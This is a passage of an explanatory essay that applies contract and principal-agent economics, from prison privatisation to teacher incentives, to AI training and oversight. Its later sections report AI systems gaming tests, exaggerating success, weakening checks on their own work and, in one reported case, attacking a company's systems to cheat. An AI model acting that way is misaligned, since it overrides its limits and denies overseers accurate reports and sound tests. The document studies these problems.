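Private provision is better than public provision if λ is below about 0.74, because an employee who is easy to replace has little reason to think of improvements. It is also better when cost cuts do little damage, which is why Hart and colleagues favour private garbage collection. In their model, private provision always costs less, but its quality can be higher or lower.

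Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought prisons fit the case for public provision, since the harm from cost-cutting might be about as large as the savings and there was little room for innovation. American prison contracts were long but left large gaps. Many relied on an accrediting body's 463 standards, which usually required a prison to have a written policy without prescribing its content. One Tennessee contract put few limits on non-deadly force, since it let guards use it to enforce the prison's rules and orders.

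The contractor ESMOR won an immigration detention contract in New Jersey by underbidding a rival, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, and ESMOR met those terms by hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It broke the contract's terms on training. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

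### Evidence from American prisons

Hart and colleagues had little data on quality. The largest later comparison is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016). It compares 14 privately run federal prisons with 14 public ones over fiscal years 2011 to 2014.

| Monthly average per 10,000 inmates, except cost | Private | Public |
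|---|---|---|
| Assaults on inmates by inmates | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults on staff by inmates | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Weapons found | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Drugs found | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Inmate deaths | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Annual cost per inmate | $22,488 | $24,426 |

The private prisons were cheaper and more violent, as the model predicts, but the comparison is weak. Nearly all the inmates in the private prisons were foreign nationals, compared with about 12 percent in the public ones. A prison may also find more weapons because it has more or because it searches harder. The GEO Group, which ran several of the private prisons, called the comparison "apples to oranges". The company had an interest in saying so, but the inspectors also said they could not account for differences between inmates, and they warned against concluding from the cost figures that private prisons are cheaper overall.

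Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, handled this problem much better. Mississippi filled its private prisons first, so when a new one opened, inmates with enough time left to serve became more likely to be sent there, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Mukherjee used private prison openings, expansions and closures to study 26,593 sentences that began between 1996 and 2004. Private prison inmates served about 90 extra days (95 percent confidence interval roughly 38 to 141).

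The likely reason is conduct violations, which parole boards consider. In private prisons, 46 percent of inmates received at least one, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. Adjusting for inmates' characteristics reduces the gap to between 9 and 14 percentage points. Mukherjee could not use the prison openings to check this gap, because the records of violations start in 2000, after most of the openings. The private prisons may have punished inmates to keep them longer, or their cheaper guards and harsher conditions may have led to more misconduct.

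Mississippi paid its contractors for each occupied bed, so they earned more when a prisoner's release was delayed. The model has no such payment, and its contractor does harm only by cutting costs. In both cases, the contractor profits from decisions that the contract leaves to it.

State law required private prisons to cost at least 10 percent less per inmate per day. Mukherjee estimates that the extra time offset about 48 percent of the saving, apparently by comparing 4.8 percent of the sentence with the 10 percent saving. But inmates serve only part of their sentences. The average private prison inmate served 2.65 years, and 90 days is 9.3 percent of that, so on the 90-day estimate the extra time offset almost the whole saving.

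The effect on reoffending is unclear. Mukherjee estimates a rise of 1.7 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5.7 to a rise of 9.1. The research review *Current status of prison privatization research on American prisons and jails* concludes that private and public prisons have about the same cost and quality on average, but that there are too few good studies to be confident. So the evidence supports the model's warning about particular decisions, such as discipline, better than it supports a general claim that private prisons are worse.

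Private prisons may also affect how many people go to prison, which the model takes as given. Washington State University's *Privatized prisons lead to more inmates, longer sentences, study finds* (2020) reports an average increase of 178 prisoners per million people a year. The research review found no evidence that privatisation caused the large growth in American incarceration up to 2009.

### Competition, reputation and monitoring

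In the model, the contractor has no rivals once the contract starts and gives no thought to the next contract. Critics can fairly object that real companies care about winning future contracts.

Competition can remove the problem entirely if users can judge quality and switch to a rival. A company that does 2√e of damage then has to charge 2√e less, so it maximises 4√e − 2√e − e and picks e = 1, the optimum. This works for restaurants, but prisoners can't leave. Hart and colleagues also point out that prisoners who could choose might prefer a prison that tolerates drugs or makes escape easy. Patients can choose a hospital, but often can't tell whether it has skimped on their care. Competition for the contract itself can make things worse if the government looks mainly at price, as the ESMOR case suggests.

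The hope of a renewed contract can also restrain a company. In the example, the contractor earns 4 from its cuts at e = 4 and 3 at e = 1, so cutting too hard earns it only 1 extra. Suppose the government notices excessive cuts with probability p and then refuses a renewal worth R to the contractor. The contractor does better by holding back if pR is greater than 1. A renewal worth 2 is enough if the government notices more than half the time, but the government also needs somewhere else to send the prisoners.

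This kind of threat seems to have worked at D. Ray James, a private federal prison in Georgia. Inmates there assaulted staff 114 times in fiscal 2012. The Bureau of Prisons formally warned the contractor that it might lose the contract, the contractor changed its personnel, and the prison recorded one assault on staff in 2014. The threat would probably have been stronger if the bureau's own prisons had not been overcrowded.

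Monitoring helps only with what the monitors check. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau's checklist for its on-site monitors did not include verifying how many officers were on duty or whether new inmates had received medical examinations. At Reeves County in Texas, the bureau left minimum staffing requirements out of the contract to save money, then added them after a riot in 2009. The bureau also changed all its prison contracts to forbid putting new inmates in disciplinary units when other beds were full, but it could do so only because inspectors had discovered private prisons doing this.

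Brazil provides the best evidence that monitoring can work. *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, by Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, examines 13 prisons in the state of Paraná from 2001 to 2006. In some of them, a company ran daily operations under an on-site warden appointed by the state. The company received a fixed fee however many inmates it held, so it had no reason to delay releases. These prisons cost less than fully public ones and did at least as well on order, security and services. The sample is small, but *Private Entrepreneurs In Public Services*, a later study of Brazilian prisons that the state took back from contractors, also found no evidence that private operation had lowered quality.

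Cabral and colleagues also modelled when a warden does better by refusing a bribe. Let w be the warden's monthly wage, δ the chance of keeping the job from one month to the next, and μ the chance of losing it for accepting a bribe. Refusing is better if the bribe is smaller than μδw/(1 − δ), the expected loss of future wages. With a wage of $3,000, δ = 0.99 and μ = 0.05, that loss is $14,850. If low quality is rarely discovered, μ is close to zero and even a small bribe is worth more to the warden than refusing. More senior officials can also be bribed. Mukherjee notes that Mississippi's prisons commissioner went to prison for taking bribes to promote private contracting.

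### What carries over to AI companies

No published work appears to apply the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model itself to AI. *Delegation Rights* (2026) comes closest, modeling a user, a company that provides an AI agent, and a platform where the agent operates the user's account. If the platform controls what the agent may do, the user and the provider invest too little in making the agent useful. If the user has that control, investment in safety is too low, because the platform and third parties bear some of the harm. The proposed solution gives the user control only when the agent meets a verifiable risk standard, so it depends on having a standard that covers the harm.

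Two other papers apply the wider theory of incomplete contracts to different questions. *Going Headless?* (2026) is about which assets a specialised AI firm should control when it depends on another company's system to send it customers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) is about getting AI systems to do what people intend.

The reasoning about cost cutting does carry over to AI. Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract. For example, an AI company might decide how long to test an update if neither its customers' contracts nor its regulators specify this. If it keeps the savings from a shorter test and others bear the damage, it chooses e by the same condition as the prison contractor, c′(e) = 1. A company that bears half the damage, perhaps through lost customers, would choose e = 2.25 in the example, giving a net gain of 0.75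 instead of 0.

The model favours public provision when innovation matters little. Innovation matters a great deal in AI, so the model doesn't imply that governments should run AI companies. Hart and colleagues could not give a clear answer for schools, where cost cuts can do serious damage but innovation is also important, and AI raises the same difficulty.

The largest difference is that a prison has a paying buyer. The government can offer less when it expects cuts, pay more for improvements, amend the contract or move its prisoners elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential AI harms fall on third parties, who can do none of this. In the example, the prison contractor chose i = 1 because the government would pay for half the benefit. If an improvement benefits only third parties who pay nothing, the company chooses i = 0 unless liability, regulation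 or its reputation gives it another reason to improve. Competition for customers doesn't help either if the customers aren't the ones harmed.

Prisoners, like outsiders harmed by an AI system, don't sign the contract that affects them. But the model assumes that the government counts prisoners' welfare as part of what it is buying and bargains accordingly. People harmed by an AI system have no such buyer acting for them, and many would need a regulator or a court to take on that role.

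## Training AI systems on the qualities that can be scored

The prison contractor neglected quality because the contract did not cover it. A similar problem can arise when an AI company trains a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score leaves out something that matters, such as writing code that protects users' data, training does little to encourage it.

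Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, a coding model might write software that passes the tests but does not otherwise work. Economists were studying the same problem in human employees by the early 1990s.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else that the tests left out. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own rating.)

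In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into tested skills and t₂ into untested ones, at a personal cost C. The school values the result at B. It sees only a test score, which equals t₁ plus random noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point. The best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of tested and untested teaching. The C terms describe how effort on one activity raises the cost of further effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested teaching that one more unit of tested teaching displaces. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra tested teaching minus the value of what it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus if the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r), because a noisy test makes their income depend on luck.

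Suppose there is no noise and a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 10. If each unit of tested teaching displaces half a unit of untested teaching, the best bonus is 10 − 5 = 5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is zero. If untested teaching is instead worth 30 a unit and each unit of tested teaching displaces half a unit of it, the best bonus is 10 − 15 = −5, so the school should penalise high scores.

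It can be best to pay a fixed wage even to a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. They assume that the job is worthless without any care, and that the contractor can switch attention freely between speed and care. Even a small bonus for speed then draws all the contractor's attention away from care. With no bonus, the contractor is still willing to do some work and divides it as the owner asks. This may explain why punctuality bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers find it easier to specify and check quality.

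Bonuses can also misdirect effort when there is only one task. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that a bonus based on something other than the employer's real objective will not generally produce the best behaviour, even from a worker who is indifferent to risk. Suppose effort e costs a mechanic e²/2. On half the cars, a unit of effort is worth 2 to the garage but adds only 1 point to the mechanic's performance score. On the other half, it is worth 1 and adds 2 points. The mechanic can tell the cars apart and works harder on those that earn more points. The best bonus is 0.8 per point, which yields an average net gain of 0.8 per car. If the mechanic instead chose effort according to its value to the garage, the average net gain would be 1.25. The loss is smaller when the score follows the value more closely.

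### The reward function as an incomplete contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores what the system does in each situation, to an incomplete contract. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers may fail to think of a situation, decide that covering it is not worth the engineering, or want something that nobody knows how to code. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the boat circled the same targets to collect points and never finished the race.

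Contracts between people have gaps too, but laws and customs fill many of them. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because they might otherwise have to pay for it, lose their good reputation or feel guilty. A robot whose reward function counts only boxes loses no reward by breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a way to draw on laws and norms from outside the reward function.

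They also apply the lesson about teachers to self-driving cars. Engineers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers. They may do best to reward speed less strongly than they could, or in some cases to leave an easily measured outcome out of the score. Most of the benefit of considerate driving goes to people who had no part in buying the car.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad the results can get when an objective omits something people value. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the sum of the squares of these four features cannot exceed 100.

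Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If it shifts attention to them gradually, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four features equal 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

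Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. In the example that value is zero, which limits the loss. Their main theorem covers worlds where at least one omitted feature can fall very far and where the achievable states that meet any given standard of welfare lie within a bounded range. In those worlds, welfare eventually drops below any given level, whichever features the objective includes.

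Small errors in an objective can also do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with a system that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to its goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the system then needs 1,000 steps to get back into position, so it averages about 0.1 per step. If waiting at the intermediate state gives 0.2 per step, the system gets more reward by never going on to the goal.

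Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system can leave the omitted features as they are, or people can keep revising the objective to include whatever currently matters most. In the recommendation example, somebody would have to stop the system when the total reached 20. That person would need to know how the community was doing, but the designers had omitted well-being because it was hard to measure.

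### How effort divides between scored and unscored qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model of teachers and contractors to AI training. They start from five axioms:

1. The system's output has N qualities that matter, and N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N.
3. The system responds to the evaluation.
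4. It has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among the qualities.
5. Tools interact, so a system with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. (This α has nothing to do with the teacher's bonus.)

Let w be what a quality is worth to the designer and r the weight that the score gives it. Wang and Huang assume that the system behaves as if each quality had an effective weight:

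- scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

They call λ the alignment gap. At λ = 0 the system pursues the designer's goals, and as λ approaches 1 it pursues only the score. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

A coding system might have two equally valuable qualities, speed and data protection, so w = 1 for both. Effort e on either one produces √e of it, so the best split of effort is 50/50. The evaluation scores only speed, with r = 1.

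When λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for speed and 0.5 for data protection. The system shifts effort until one more unit of effort would add the same weighted amount to either quality. The slope of √e is 1/(2√e), so this happens when 1/√e₁ = 0.5/√e₂, or e₁ = 4e₂, which means speed gets 80 percent of the effort.

| Alignment gap λ | Effort on speed | Effort on data protection | Total output relative to the optimum |
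|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 94.9% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 4% | 83.2% |

At λ = 0.5, total output is only 5 percent below the optimum, but the code is 26 percent better on speed and 37 percent worse on data protection. If the customer wants speed and the data belongs to other people, the customer gains and outsiders lose.

To prove that unscored qualities always get too little effort, Wang and Huang divide each quality's effective weight by its true value. For an unscored quality the ratio is 1 − λ. For a scored one it is 1 − λ + λr/w, which is always higher. Suppose an unscored quality got at least as much effort as at the optimum. The scored qualities have higher ratios, so the system would put more effort into them than the optimum calls for, and it would not reduce its effort on any other unscored quality. The total would then exceed the effort available, which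 is impossible. (This version of the proof assumes that every quality gets some effort.)

Wang and Huang call the ratio a distortion index and propose using it to predict problems before a system's release. Engineers can often calculate how strongly a reward model, the scoring program, responds to each quality. Suppose accuracy and pleasantness are equally valuable, but human raters are easily swayed by pleasantness, so the reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and pleasantness 1.5. At λ = 0.5 the indices are 0.75 and 1.25, and accuracy gets only 26 percent of the effort, which results in a system that flatters its users.

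However, whether a quality gets too much effort or too little depends on how its index compares with the others, so Wang and Huang are wrong to treat 1 as the dividing line. If the reward weight on speed in the coding example were 0.9, speed's index would be 0.95, which by their rule means too little effort, yet speed would still get 78 percent of the effort.

They also argue that scoring more qualities and giving the system better goals are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. In the example, though, the two are substitutes. Scoring data protection at its true value would restore the 50/50 split, a gain worth 17 percent of the optimum at λ = 0.8 but only 5 percent at λ = 0.5. So developers have the most reason to improve a system's goals when they can't score the qualities that matter.

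Their model also leaves out the reason for training on scores, which is that it can make an AI system more capable, just as a bonus can make an employee work harder. They hold total effort fixed, so λ = 0 is always best. In the example at λ = 0.5, an 11 percent increase in total effort would make up for the lost output, but effort on data protection would return to its optimal level only if total effort rose by 150 percent.

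### Whether more tools make the problem worse

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking grows "without bound" as developers give AI systems more tools. Under their fifth axiom, if one in five pairs of tools interacts, 10 tools produce at least 19 qualities and 100 tools produce at least 1,090. Engineers who evaluate one quality per tool would cover at most 53 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 9 percent with 100.

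It does not follow that the distortion grows. Wang and Huang cite their earlier proof for this step, but that proof compares a system with its own optimum, not with a system that has different coverage. The table extends the coding example to more qualities, only one of which is scored.

| Number of qualities | λ = 0.5, reward weight 1 | λ = 0.5, reward weight equal to the number of qualities | λ close to 1, reward weight 1 |
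|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.9% | 89.4% | 71% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 55.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 19.7% | 10% |

*Total output relative to the optimum*

With a reward weight of 1, the loss nearly disappears. The system discounts 99 of the 100 qualities equally, by half, which doesn't change how it divides effort among them. The scored quality gets 4 percent of the effort when it should get 1 percent. With these weights, output stays above 94 percent of the optimum whatever share of the qualities the evaluation covers.

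The claim therefore seems to need another assumption, such as a reward weight that rises with the number of qualities. The weight could rise this way if developers attach the value of the whole job to the one quality they can test. The claim would also hold if λ approached 1 as systems gained tools. Wang and Huang's later sections consider nonlinear goals, correlated qualities and changes over time, but add neither assumption.

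They also argue that a single overall score makes things worse because it gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But a single score that weighted every quality correctly would lead to exactly the right split among those qualities. As in Baker's analysis, the result depends mainly on how closely the score follows the value.

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will put effort into weakening the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They offer only a partial proof.

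### Reward hacking in current models

Much of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, because auditors can read a record of what the AI did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge 3,810 successful attempts. The table shows results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. A task counts as hacked if at least one successful attempt exploited the test.

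| Developer | Model | Share of solved tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Many of the hacks used the project's version history, where the model could find the official solution. In another benchmark, a user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The AI invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result starting with those characters.

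The fall in hacking among the latest models is encouraging, but Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment, because the test set-ups differed and some may have made the answers harder to reach. The newest models also solved fewer of the tasks that earlier ones had hacked, though this explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved, the hacking rate still dropped from 67 to 11 percent.

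Closing one loophole can leave another open. After the researchers removed the answer from one task's version history, one of seven new attempts read another copy of it elsewhere. In another task, three AI models had reconstructed a robot by downloading a description of it. With internet access blocked, only one of their nine new attempts succeeded.

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. In 2025 the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another, perhaps partly because the scoring program was visible in the first set. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, the model that was trained by reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6 percent, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That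 comparison suggests that training on scores encourages hacking, but it covers only one family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different tests or inferring from them that larger models hack more.

Instructions have not reliably prevented hacking either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR results from 2025 in which the hacking rate was 80 percent with the original prompt, 70 percent with an added request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

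Cheating can make a model's abilities very hard to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

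These figures measure cheating, whereas the economic model predicts a broader neglect of whatever the score omits. *SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this prediction. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The AI can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code size. This fits Wang and Huang's idea that interactions multiply faster than tests, although some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of large programs rather than neglect.

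The problem also occurs outside tests. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce, which found that AI systems often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work in coding sessions with real users. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

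### Whether an AI system is like an employee

Employees want money and free time before they sign a contract, and a bonus persuades them to do things they would otherwise avoid. An AI system has no life outside work, and its designer chooses its goals, so it is fair to ask why a theory about self-interested people should apply to it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection themselves and reply that a conflict requires only a difference between the reward function and what people want. A system that acts to raise its score will do so even when this makes people worse off, whether or not it has interests of its own. They call such systems "weakly strategic", and reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might manipulate people or rewrite their own reward functions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues similarly, but without the employment analogy, that hacking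 is inevitable because any score compresses a complicated goal into less information.

This reply assumes that trained systems pursue the score. Axel Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on documents implying opposite grader preferences, then checked whether the copies behaved differently. Versions of o3 from partway through its training often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. These versions had received no safety training, so the result is weak evidence of how far the released model seeks reward.

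Some of the theory depends on human motives. The part about risk has no obvious counterpart in AI, and a fixed wage works only because the contractor will do some work without a bonus. An untrained neural network does nothing useful. Developers can come closer to a fixed wage by training a model to imitate human writing and then training it only lightly on scores.

In other ways the analogy may understate the problem. In these economic models, a bonus changes what employees do but not their preferences, whereas training can change an AI system's goals. Rogero reports that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training went on, which would correspond to a rising λ. Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One partial remedy, which has no real equivalent in employment contracts, is to tell the model during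 training that hacking is acceptable, so that it does not learn to disobey instructions when it hacks.

The analogy also has only two parties, the designer and the AI system. Closing the alignment gap makes the system pursue the designer's goals, but those goals may leave out harm to other people. If a company puts no value on protecting outsiders' data, w is zero for that quality, and even a perfectly aligned system will spend no effort on it.

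## Using the work of AI agents without checking it

A person who checks an AI system's work can still catch it neglecting something that its training never scored. But checking takes time, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can produce work faster than people can read it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model around this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work). They argue that a shortage of human checking will limit how much an economy gains from AI, and that firms will use more and more work that nobody has checked.

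### What agents can do and what people can check

The model numbers all tasks from 0 to 1, starting with the easiest to automate. Each task i has two costs:

- cost to automate = i / K, where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the AI
- cost to verify = w × t / S, where w is the human wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience

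The time t is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for a venture-capital investment. An investor may need only an afternoon to read an agent's recommendation, but Catalini and colleagues count all the years of waiting as a cost, because whoever approved the investment stays responsible for it during that time.

A firm uses an agent for a task when automating it costs less than w, the cost of having a person do it. The firm can afford to check the work when checking costs less than its verification budget B, the most it will pay for a check. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share of tasks that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the fraction of the agents' work that people can afford to verify.

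Suppose agents are cheaper for 80 percent of tasks, people can afford to verify 60 percent, and 48 percent are in both groups. The gap between the first two shares is 20 percentage points, but agents do 32 percent of all tasks without an affordable check, because 12 percent of tasks are ones that people can afford to verify but agents don't do. The verifiable share, which is the fraction of agents' tasks that people can afford to verify, is 48/80, or 0.6. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative while agents do plenty of unchecked work, so the verifiable share is the better guide to the danger.

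Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while people have limited time to gain experience. They take wages and verification budgets as given, but firms would presumably raise their budgets if unchecked work began to cost them a lot of money. Catalini and colleagues sketch how budgets might respond but leave the full analysis to a later version of the paper.

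### Why a firm skips the check

Suppose an agent updates a clinic's booking website, and a careful review of the new code would cost $300. The update has a 2 percent chance of exposing patients' records, which would do $50,000 of harm. The clinic would bear $10,000 of that harm in repairs and lost business.

The clinic's own expected loss is 2 percent of $10,000, or $200, so it saves money by skipping the $300 review. Patients bear the other $800 of expected harm. If the review would have caught the fault, skipping it saves $300 but causes $1,000 of expected harm. In general, a firm skips the check when the chance of failure times its own loss is less than the cost of checking. This clinic would pay for the review only if it bore at least 30 percent of the harm.

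Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use. The firm that does the checking gets only a little of that benefit, which is another reason for it to check too little.

### The leak

To add up the damage across the economy, Catalini and colleagues start with L, the total amount of work that agents do. People can't afford to verify a share 1 − s of it, where s is the verifiable share. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow human intent, so a share 1 − τ of the unchecked work goes wrong. Multiplying these together gives the leak:

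X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

They call X a "Trojan Horse" externality because the faulty work looks like good work until the harm appears.

| Agent labour | Alignment | Verifiable share | Checked work | Unchecked work | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | 140 | 14 |

People check 60 units in both cases. All 100 extra units therefore go unchecked, and a tenth of them are faulty, which adds 10 to the leak. (The formula assumes that a check catches every fault.)

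In the model, only checked work adds to output, so doubling the agents' labour only increases the leak. This seems too harsh, because at an alignment of 0.9, 126 of the 140 unchecked units did what people wanted. If those count, the expansion adds 90 good units and 10 bad ones. Ignoring the cost of running the agents, the expansion is worthwhile if a bad unit does less than nine times as much harm as a good unit does good. The model does not include an estimate of that ratio.

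Catalini and colleagues subtract the leak, X, directly from the output available for investment, so it slows growth by definition. Each unit of leak reduces that output by one unit, whether the fault is a security hole that nobody ever finds or one that exposes a million people. The equation also subtracts the loss immediately, although they argue that the harm can stay hidden for years.

The leak also includes faults that hurt only the firm that skipped the check, which are not externalities. One of the paper's examples of hidden risk is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses. Zillow itself bore much of that risk. If 10 of the 14 units in the table hurt only the firms using the agents, the external harm is 4 units. A firm may misjudge the other 10, but it has a strong incentive to learn because it bears the losses.

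When harm does fall on others, how much the firm checks depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 units of labour are faulty, and we now assume that each faulty unit does 1 of harm unless someone checks it. Checking a share s of the work costs 6.25s², so the marginal cost of checking is 12.5s. If the firm pays for a fraction ℓ of the harm, its marginal saving from checking is 10ℓ. The firm checks until the two are equal, at s = 0.8ℓ.

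| Fraction of harm the firm pays for | Share of work checked | Cost of checking | Leak | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A quarter | 20% | 0.25 | 8 | 8.25 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even a firm that pays for all the harm leaves a fifth of the work unchecked, because checking the rest would cost more than it saves. Leaving some work unchecked is therefore socially optimal. Liability and insurance can raise ℓ, but they have limits, which are discussed in a later section.

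### Vanishing junior jobs

Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine work themselves. If agents take over the routine work, Catalini and colleagues argue, the economy will later run short of people who can check the agents. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, and fades at a rate d. It settles at:

S = (routine work + simulated practice) / d

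Suppose people spend 40 percent of their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, and experience fades by 10 percent a year. Then S settles at 4. If agents take over three quarters of the routine work, S falls to 1 and the cost to verify quadruples, so the clinic's review costs $1,200 instead of $300. People could restore S to 4 by spending 30 percent of their time on simulated practice, but somebody would have to pay for it.

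Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the first step of the argument but does not show that experts are becoming scarce or worse at checking. The equation assumes that people learn nothing from checking, which seems doubtful for a junior programmer who spends all day finding faults in an agent's code.

In another part of the paper, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so experienced checkers cost more per task. On that assumption, a fall in S would lower the cost to verify, which counts against the argument.

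### AI that checks AI

A firm that finds human checkers too expensive can use a second AI system. Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong and the firm believes its AI checker misses one error in ten, so it expects one faulty result to get through. If both systems tend to make the same mistakes, the checker might miss six of the ten. Catalini and colleagues call this a false-confidence trap, because checking is cheap and a large share of the work seems verifiable, while more faults get through. They assume that shared errors make alignment decline much faster, but do not estimate by how much.

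*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, wrote working, secure programs in 86.7 percent of its attempts at 48 tasks. Giving it five attempts at each task raised the success rate only to 87.5 percent, because the same six tasks came out insecure every time. If the failures had been independent, at least one of the five attempts would nearly always have succeeded. But a system that used the same model to evaluate and revise its own code reached 93.3 percent on the first attempt. So checking can be useful even when the checker shares many of the agent's blind spots.

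### Security flaws in AI-written code

Software provides the best evidence on unchecked work, because researchers can test a finished program by attacking it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around 150 real security flaws and asked six AI agents to write the missing code, at three scales ranging from a single function to a large part of a project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it could be exploited.

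Between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of the agents' solutions worked, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1 percent of tasks. A customer who tried out the software would usually be satisfied with it, even though it usually had a security hole. However, Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases where earlier code had contained a flaw, so the failure rate for ordinary code should be much lower.

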